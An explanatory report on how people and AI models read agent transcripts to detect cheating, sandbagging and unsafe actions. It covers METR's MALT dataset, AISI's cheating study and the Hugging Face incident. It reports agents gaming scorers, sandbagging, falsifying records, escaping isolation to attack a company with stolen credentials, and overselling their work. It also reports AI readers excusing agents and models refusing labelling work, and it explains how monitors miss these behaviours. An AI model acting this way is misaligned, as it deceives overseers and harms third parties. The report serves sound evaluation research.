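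Al-Kaswan and colleagues' raters often needed several hours to grade a transcript at first, and just under an hour once they knew the challenges. Three-way labelling and review for *OSReward* took about 800 hours. Few evaluators have time to get every transcript read twice, but a second reading of a random sample, plus every transcript whose label could change the conclusion, would take much less time.

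### Agreement and correctness

Two readers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If neither recognises a soft refusal, they will find no problem in the same transcripts and get a high kappa. If both miss a faulty answer key, they will agree that the agent failed. Training readers together makes this more likely, because they learn the same blind spots along with the definitions.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared a human reader's labels with estimates of how an agent's chance of success changed during each run. The reader, who had a software engineering background, looked for the decisive mistake in 30 failed runs and ten successful ones without knowing which were which. The reader was careful and avoided flagging the successful runs, but most of the marks on failed runs fell where the agent's chance of success had already dropped or wasn't changing.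 Adding a second reader with the same habits would have raised agreement without making the marks more accurate.

The study had only one human reader, so it can't show how common this is. It does suggest treating a reader's explanation of why an attack failed as a hypothesis to test, as Shao and colleagues did with their hint, even when other readers agree with it.

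## The MALT dataset and AI readers tested against human labels

People can't read every transcript, so evaluators leave much of the reading to AI models. Evaluators can measure how often those models are right by giving them transcripts that people have already labelled and comparing the answers. METR released a collection for this purpose in October 2025, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). METR had already begun using AI readers in its own assessments without any known answers to test them against.

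### How METR built the collection

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly from the software and research tasks METR uses for its time horizons. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them. They judged 1,014 benign and labelled a problem behaviour in the other 1,676. METR presumes the remaining 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

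That 6% would be about 490 transcripts with a behaviour nobody labelled, and an AI reader that correctly flagged them would seem to be raising false alarms. A reader that catches 85% of problem transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones would flag 9.8% of the presumed benign transcripts, so its false alarm rate would look about twice as high as it is. METR avoided this by testing its AI readers only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

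| Origin | Behaviour | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Cheating | 103 |
| Natural | Giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Natural | Reasoning about the task itself | 15 |
| Natural | Other, such as recognising a test or hard-coding answers | 34 |
| Prompted | Behaviour resembling sandbagging | 1,505 |

The natural examples come from ordinary runs, and some have more than one label. METR found the cheating by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and using AI classification. People then checked each case. Cheating that left none of these traces is probably underrepresented, so an AI reader may do better on these 103 transcripts than on cheating in general. METR also warns that the counts don't show how common each behaviour is.

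METR looked for natural sandbagging but didn't find any, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. Depending on the instructions, the model made deliberate mistakes, refused under a pretext, or imitated a weaker model. METR chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic made its raw reasoning available and the model followed such instructions far more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen models did.

The model's reasoning often mentioned the instructions, which would have given the answer away. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the natural transcripts through the same process so that the editing wouldn't be a clue. A check of 100 transcripts found no incorrect edits, but by the rule of three, the error rate could still be up to about 3%.

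### What an AUROC of 0.96 means

METR split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk, so that the AI reader always had the task description. The reader gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. An evaluator who uses such scores has to choose a cutoff for flagging a transcript. A lower cutoff catches more cheating but raises more false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off. The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every cutoff. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen transcript with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect reader gets 1.

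Suppose an AI reader gives four cheating transcripts scores of 10, 9, 6 and 0, and five honest ones scores of 7, 2, 0, 0 and 0. There are 20 ways to pair a cheating transcript with an honest one. The cheating transcript scores higher in 14 pairs and ties in three, so

AUROC = (14 + 3 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.775

With a cutoff of 6, the reader catches three of the four cheating transcripts and wrongly flags one honest one. With a cutoff of 8, it catches two and wrongly flags none. The fourth cheating transcript scored 0, so the reader can catch it only by flagging every transcript.

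METR's best AI reader, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC covers every cutoff, including impractical ones that would flag half of all honest transcripts. METR therefore also reported the catch rate at a false alarm rate of 5%, roughly the most it thought its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best readers caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging, which METR's summary rounds to 80% to 90%. Since MALT has only 103 natural examples of cheating, the 95% confidence interval for the cheating figure is about 79% to 93%.

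The test behind the main results was easier than real use in one respect, because the AI reader only had to tell transcripts with the behaviour from entirely benign ones. In an actual assessment, a scanner for cheating also reads transcripts in which the agent gives up, hard-codes an answer or tries something odd and fails. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. It found that a more capable AI reader was better at telling cheating from honest failure. The distinction matters in hard hacking tests, where most attempts fail, because a reader with few false alarms overall could still be wrong about many of the failures.

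MALT labels attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, so an AI reader's catch rate on MALT doesn't show how well the reader can judge which tasks an agent passed by cheating.

The AI readers missed some obvious cases. In one run, the agent interfered with the way the scorer measured its program's speed. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a 0, saying the agent had made legitimate improvements. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found a few obvious cases that its AI readers had not flagged. Lowering the cutoff would catch few misses of this kind, because the readers mostly gave scores of 0 or 10. METR thinks better prompts and more capable models would help. It had used the same unrefined prompt for every model, which may be why the Claude models did rather poorly as readers.

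### What access to the chain of thought changed

METR also hid the agents' chain of thought from the AI readers. This made little difference to detecting cheating, because an agent that cheats usually has to do something visible, such as write the code for the shortcut. But the comparison rests on only a few cheating transcripts with a visible chain of thought.

Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging meaningfully harder to detect. A deliberate mistake may produce the same code as an honest one, and in those cases only the reasoning tells them apart. A developer that withholds its model's reasoning therefore hinders evaluators more when they look for sandbagging than when they look for cheating.

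Rewriting the chain of thought affected the AI readers' performance less than removing it did. METR made versions of the transcripts with a chain of thought that was shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or in a mixture of languages, and the AI readers did about as well as before. But another model wrote these versions from reasoning that was originally clear. A model that reasons obscurely from the start might leave out the incriminating part.

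The prompted examples probably exaggerate how useful the chain of thought is. Many explicitly state an intent to sabotage the task, which a model that sandbagged without being told to might never write. METR has no natural examples of severe sandbagging for comparison. The 0.91 therefore measures how well an AI reader recognises fairly open sabotage, nearly all of it by a single model following instructions.

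Sandbagging is much harder to detect when it is better hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Marks and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well.

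A transcript of that kind of sandbagging might contain nothing wrong. If an agent fails the depot task by guessing passwords until its budget runs out, it looks like an agent that didn't notice the missing check. The failure becomes suspicious only if the same agent finds similar flaws whenever the task is described as ordinary debugging. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues make the general point that a judge reading one transcript at a time misses failures that show up only across several. METR likewise recommends comparing an agent's results across tasks, and advises against relying on transcript reading to catch sandbagging.

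### When the behaviour is rare

Even an accurate AI reader produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and an AI reader catches 85% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 85 of the 100 cheating transcripts and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 85 of the 580 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

The same reader does far better when cheating is common:

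| Transcripts with cheating | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 (33%) | 2,805 | 335 | 89% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 or 9 | about 500 | 2% |

When Dreadnode ran Cybench without an instruction against cheating, a third of the attempts involved cheating, which makes those runs similar to the first row. An evaluator could almost trust the flags on those runs without checking them. In a test where cheating is rare, treating every flag as a cheated pass would remove far more honest results than cheated ones.

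The flags are still useful in the 1% case if people check them. Human graders of capture-the-flag attempts needed about an hour per transcript once they had practised. At that rate, people would find 85 of the 100 cases by reading the 580 flagged transcripts in 580 hours, while reading every transcript would take 10,000 hours. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with the catch rate unchanged, for half the flags to be correct. METR says its AI readers have a lot of room to improve for anyone who can accept only very few false alarms.

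### A rerun with newer models

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), published on October 15, reran METR's test on MALT with two of the original AI readers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also added a second collection of transcripts, in which agents did risky things while working for real users. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that GPT-5 had caught 98% of cheating in the study, and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

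The strongest AI readers caught nearly all the cheating and around 80% of the sandbagging at a false alarm rate of 5%. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the function that scored its work. Every AI reader flagged this, but they missed some less obvious cases.

GPT-5's 98% is well above the 87% that METR reported for its best readers. METR published only 7,179 of the 10,919 transcripts and shares the rest on request, so the two tests may not have used the same ones. With so few examples of cheating, a different selection could change the result by several points. The newer models were apparently little better at detecting sandbagging, for which all the examples were still artificial. OpenTools gives a range of 71% to 81%, close to METR's 78%.

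MALT has only 1,676 transcripts with a labelled behaviour, too few for 2,000 real catches, so that figure is probably a projection to a larger number of transcripts. With a catch rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio of false alarms to real catches implies that about 3.3% of transcripts contained cheating. If only 1% did, there would be about five false alarms for every real catch. The ratio depends on how often agents cheat as well as on the AI readers, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a different test.

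Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. An evaluator has to count such refusals separately from transcripts in which the AI reader found nothing.

They conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. Estimating how common it is requires a correction for the reader's errors:

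true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example above, the AI reader flagged 5.8% of the transcripts, and (5.8 − 5) / (85 − 5) gives the true 1%. But this works only if the evaluator knows the false alarm rate very precisely. METR reviewed 1,014 benign transcripts, and if the measured rate on that many were 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The estimate of cheating could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. If a third of transcripts contained cheating, the same uncertainty would only put the estimate between about 32% and 34%. Hall and Thompson's second conclusion is therefore sound for common behaviours but doubtful for rare ones, at least until someone measures false alarms on many more transcripts.

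### Adjusting for strict and lenient readers

Some AI readers flag more than people do, and some flag less. Kappa doesn't show which of two readers is stricter. AISI's statistical framework, *Skewed Score* (2025), estimates this at the same time as it estimates the performance of the model under test. In a simplified form, for labels that are either yes or no, it fits

log-odds of a flag = baseline + agent + reader + transcript

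The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a flag to the chance of no flag. The "agent" term represents how often this model shows the behaviour, the "reader" term represents how strict the reader is, and the "transcript" term represents whether all readers tend to flag a particular transcript.

Suppose people flag 10% of a set of transcripts and an AI reader flags 20% of the same set. The odds of a transcript being flagged are 1 to 9 for people and 1 to 4 for the AI reader, or 2.25 times as high. If that ratio holds for another agent, and the AI reader flags 49% of its transcripts, people would have flagged about 30%. Without this adjustment, an evaluator who had people read one agent's transcripts and an AI model read the other's would mistake a difference between readers for a difference between agents.

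The framework can group readers by type, which helps show whether AI readers in general differ from people or whether one of them is unusual. It can also identify transcripts on which readers disagree more than usual, which are worth a closer look. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each term and a probability for that range, instead of a single figure. This is useful when people have labelled only a few dozen transcripts.

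An evaluator could add a term for particular pairs of reader and agent. Hall and Thompson ask whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, and the term would measure any leniency toward that model. MALT is poorly suited to measuring this because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging in the dataset.

None of this identifies which of the 580 flags are false. The adjustment also treats the human labels as correct, so it can't correct for behaviour that both people and AI models overlook.

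### A rubric, a "tough call" flag and a sceptical second reader

An evaluator can also try to prevent false alarms. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce did this for 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of coding agents. The study measured overselling, in which the agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence supports, and the weakening of a monitoring or review process without permission.

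Claude Fable drafted a long rubric for each behaviour, and the researchers revised it. Under Transluce's rubric for overselling, the AI reader collects the agent's claims about its work, looks for evidence for each claim in the transcript, and judges whether a reasonable user would be misled. The reader must quote the claim and the evidence before giving a verdict. The rubric also lists things that don't count as overselling, such as an enthusiastic tone or a gap that the agent admits in the same message.

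The verdict covers whether the behaviour occurred, whether that was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. A tough call is one where the arguments on both sides are about equally strong, so that repeated readings would go each way about half the time. It isn't enough that a stricter reader might disagree. In one worked example, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link into the code and checked several neighbouring features properly. Under the rubric, this is overselling, but it is a tough call and not severe.

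A case is severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In another example, an agent asked the user questions and got empty replies 16 times. It invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions. This was severe because it was flagrant, even though the user noticed and little harm resulted.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 apply the rubrics to 100 random sessions, checked severe cases by hand and rewrote the instructions. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every case that Opus had called severe. It wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour had not occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubrics again.

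| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening oversight | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Rates this low would be meaningless if the reader had a 5% false alarm rate. The 0.0% means that at most one of the 3,671 sessions received a severe flag for weakening oversight, so the false alarm rate on similar sessions was probably no higher than about 0.15%. At that rate, the 9,900 honest transcripts in the earlier example would produce about 15 false alarms instead of 495. But "severe" is a much narrower category than "cheating", and a reader that misses most cases would also produce few flags. Transluce designed the procedure mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so its rates may be too low.

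A second reader that sees only flagged cases increases the number of missed cases. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, flagging 85% of real cases and 5% of the others, and its mistakes are independent. Of the 580 flags in the example, it would keep about 72 of the 85 correct ones and 25 of the 495 false alarms. About three quarters of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the number of missed cases would rise from 15 to 28. Assuming independent mistakes is also optimistic. Using models from two developers, as Transluce did, may help, but METR, quoted by Hall and Thompson, found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A second reader that did this would overturn correct flags as well as false ones.

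For a dangerous capability assessment, a second reader should therefore also check some of the unflagged transcripts. The "tough call" flag can help people decide what else to read if the AI reader uses it. METR's readers almost never gave a middling score, so an evaluator should test the flag by running the same reader several times on the same transcripts. If the verdict changes on transcripts that the reader didn't mark as tough calls, the flag is missing some doubtful cases.

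## Two investigations from 2026 and what transcripts and their readers miss

MALT can't show what human and AI readers both overlook, or what happens when the transcripts are incomplete. Two investigations from the summer of 2026 ran into these problems. In July, AISI reported how often models tried to cheat in its hacking tests. In August, three outside researchers published their reading of about 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

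### How often five models tried to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers capture-the-flag tasks that limit what the agent may do. AISI counts a run as cheating if the agent tries to reach its goal by a shortcut that breaks a rule or goes outside the task's scope, even if the shortcut fails. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the same rates.

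| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

The intervals assume the runs are independent, so they are too narrow if many runs repeat the same tasks. Chance could explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The rates are far below the 33.0% that Kouremetis and colleagues found on Cybench without a rule against cheating, and closer to the 8.5% to 18.6% they found with such a rule.

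AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more, but five models from two developers are too few to settle the question.

A language model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much the monitor missed. Because the monitor may have missed some cases, AISI calls its rates lower bounds.

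The true rates could be somewhat higher. If the monitor caught 87% of cheating, as METR's best readers did on MALT, and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's rate would be about 16%. Cheating that people find by hand is probably easier to spot than other cheating, so the test may overstate how much cheating the monitor catches. But the rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, and AISI doesn't publish the monitor's error rates. A false alarm rate of 2% would account for about nine of Mythos Preview's 37 flagged runs.

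These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating, but that claim depends on how well manual review catches it.

### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

Asking a model whether it had cheated would take much less work than reading its transcript. AISI tried this and found that the models did not consistently admit to cheating and called their actions wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed. AISI notes that some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Asking about a specific action, such as whether the agent searched for a published solution, would avoid part of that problem, but an evaluator would still have to check the answer.

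Reading the chain of thought was not enough to detect the cheating either. AISI had full access to the reasoning of only three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and they often did not mention the cheating there. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it adjusts how much it reasons at each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

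AISI concludes that self-reports and the chain of thought are not "robust methods for identifying cheating behaviours". This conclusion does not rule out transcript review, because a transcript also contains the agent's tool calls and their outputs. AISI says it can often detect cheating by combining manual review with tools such as its monitor. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* reports this correctly. AISI warns that the combination may work less well as models become more capable.

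This fits METR's finding on MALT that AI readers detected cheating about as well without the chain of thought as with it. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the cheating is therefore less of a problem for a reader who checks the agent's actions than for one who looks for an admission.

### Whether newer models cheat less

More recent figures look much better for some models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Not all new models did as well. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan also tested in November, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

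The difference between GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and the 12.6% AISI found for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that cheating fell by a factor of 11, because the tasks were different. AISI used hacking tasks, which encourage an agent to look for ways around obstacles, while Gray Swan's tasks are closer to office work. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. Gray Swan's score is also an average over only 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%.

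The same models can have very different rates on different tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On an unfinished benchmark described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%.

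One possible reason is that a model behaves better when a task is recognisably a test. In a test with a deliberately tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings of this quick experiment very tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may not carry over to real work.

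Training can also lower the measured rate of cheating without lowering the real one. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. If developers train against monitors similar to the ones evaluators use, transcripts could show less cheating while scores became less trustworthy.

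### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must each attack a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also tried to mislead the scorer and alter the records of their actions.

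About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had already been unable to use a time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated the key findings of OpenAI's investigation.

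The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI (also reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

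They could not have read everything themselves. Practised human graders take an hour per transcript, so reading 1,300 transcripts would take 1,300 hours. Three people working ten-hour days for six days have 180 hours. Many of these transcripts were also far longer than usual, at several million tokens each.

Most pass rates also assume that each transcript records one agent's independent attempt, which wasn't true in this incident. An agent that passes may have relied on the work of hundreds of others. Some agents also risked their own tasks by running experiments for the group, and several apparently crashed their own runs. A reader who had only one of those transcripts might mistake a spurious failure for incompetence.

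### Why 285 transcripts were not enough

The investigators received about 80 transcripts on their first visit and about 200 more later. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the attack's steps. That was a sensible way to find the attackers, but it could miss agents that contributed in less obvious ways. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

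To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues used the message board as a second record. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, but six out of 15 is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI therefore repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

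For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board during the incident. The investigators already had some of these. In a new sample of 100 messages, they identified the likely author of 99 and, for 93 of them, the exact action that had sent the message.

The investigators concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The rest was missing because some transcripts ended early or lost a stretch when the agent's machine reset. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. One author out of 100 was missing, so the true share of missing authors could be as high as 4.7%, and the 93 exact matches are consistent with a true rate of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that resets lost 3% to 4% of the activity makes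 the conclusion about the transcripts more convincing.

The fuller set gave the investigators more information and corrected a misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the group's projects, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. They also did not discover until the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of some transcripts.

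"Complete" here means complete within limits OpenAI set. The company chose the dates, and the investigators could request data but not collect it themselves. Agents also communicated in other places, though the investigators believe these carried only a small part of the traffic. The set contains only agents that found the board, so its percentages don't apply to the tens of thousands OpenAI launched.

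### When an AI reader takes the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators had it search the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, rate the most relevant entries from 1 to 5 and write up the results, which came to well over a thousand pages. They checked selected passages by hand, but the messages were hard to understand out of context, and so were the AI readers' reports.

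Some errors were ordinary. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a chart it made, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack.

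Wijk and colleagues worry that this made their account too charitable about deception and too impressed by the agents' skill and coordination. In a dangerous capability assessment, the same bias could lead a reader to mistake a pass obtained by cheating for a legitimate one, or to believe a failed agent's claim that it had nearly succeeded.

People can make the same mistake. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first believed the model's explanation over the flag. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

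One possible safeguard is for a reader to judge the rules, tool calls and outputs before seeing the agent's reasoning or its summary of the work. The reasoning can still be valuable afterwards. In the Hugging Face case, agents often openly discussed why they were joining an attack they knew was out of scope.

The results also depended on how a search was worded. A search for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts found at least 20%, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found about 50%. A general search for deception had missed the falsified records altogether. A search written specifically for them found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the set, but still missed a case the investigators knew about.

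The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. They saw no sign of this but were not confident they would have noticed. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI readers.

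### Checking a transcript against other records

All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. More skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, so a transcript without signs of tampering proves little. The investigators argue more convincingly that agents would probably have passed through intermediate stages before tampering that skilfully, and they found no such stages.

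Some agents edited log files on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators think agents probably didn't change the messages, but they can't rule it out. Evaluators can avoid this doubt by copying records to a place the agent can't reach while the test runs.

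A separate log is still only as reliable as the information that enters it, so evaluators need to check important claims against another system. In the depot task, the transcript might show the administrator's note and the correct flag. If the service keeps its own list of requests on another machine, the evaluator can confirm that the agent asked for note number 1. A record of network traffic would show whether the agent also looked for a published solution. Neither record would show whether the model had remembered the flag.

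The investigators also checked their timeline against known times. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so they had estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but one prediction was about nine hours off where known times were scarce. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched them well.

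System records can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for in the transcripts. On July 28, 2026, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win approval. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, then examined all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions across ten of them, beginning on July 25.

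The transcripts were therefore essential for working out what had happened, but up to three days passed without them alerting anyone. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test. An alert also revealed the most extreme case in AISI's cheating study, in which an agent given a task that was accidentally impossible tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service.

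Evaluators can build this kind of evidence into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to programming tasks, and the test environment automatically detects when an agent uses them. This avoids relying on a human or AI reader's judgment, but only for the planted shortcuts. An agent might find a different shortcut, or recognise the planted one as a test, as Fable 5.2 may have done.

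Making sure tasks can be solved would remove one common reason to cheat. Impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face incident and to the extreme case from AISI's study. In some runs in AISI's July incident, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to act outside its permitted limits. But in others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still took unauthorised actions.

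## A safety case for lack of cyber capability, and how to report readers' judgments

A developer may argue in a safety case that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases date from 1965, when the UK formally introduced them for the nuclear industry. Engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

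Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted a safety case about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They use an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A developer whose model has the ability needs a different argument, for example that safeguards would stop the model or that the model would reliably choose not to cause harm.

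### From an overall claim to a test score

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. Nobody can test this directly, so Goemans and colleagues break it into smaller claims or replace it with similar claims that are easier to test. They also list defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail.

The safety case first separates attacks that use known techniques from entirely new kinds of attack. A developer can't test for the new kinds in advance, so it has to watch for them after release and have plans to revise the safety case and take the model offline.

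For known techniques, the developer describes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an attacker with some technical skill but little knowledge of security has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the model can't raise this attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks that would cause unacceptable harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

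The developer then replaces this claim with the claim that the model does no better than apprentices at finding and exploiting flaws in capture-the-flag tasks. It has to use experiments with people or expert opinion to show that the tasks and the threshold are good stand-ins for the real attack. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on.

Finally, the developer has to show that the low score is accurate, which means showing that the test ran without serious errors and that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging can explain the result. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see both the record of the elicitation work and transcripts of individual runs.

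### Where the argument depends on transcripts

Transcript readers can support or undermine four claims about the score.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks worked | The tools ran, the target responded and the scorer accepted correct flags | A missing program, an unreachable target or a correct flag marked wrong |
| The failures were genuine | The agent reached the hard part, tried relevant approaches and got stuck | Refusals, or failures before the agent reached the step being tested |
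| Elicitation was adequate | Attempts had stopped making progress well before the budget ran out | A new prompt, tool or larger budget that turns failures into successes |
| The model did not sandbag | No sign of deliberate mistakes in the reasoning or actions | Much better results on similar problems that don't look like a danger test |

A finding weakens the safety case less when the score is far below the threshold. Two refusals in 710 attempts would hardly matter, but refusals in 30% of transcripts, as with B4, would undermine almost any claim that a model lacks the capability.

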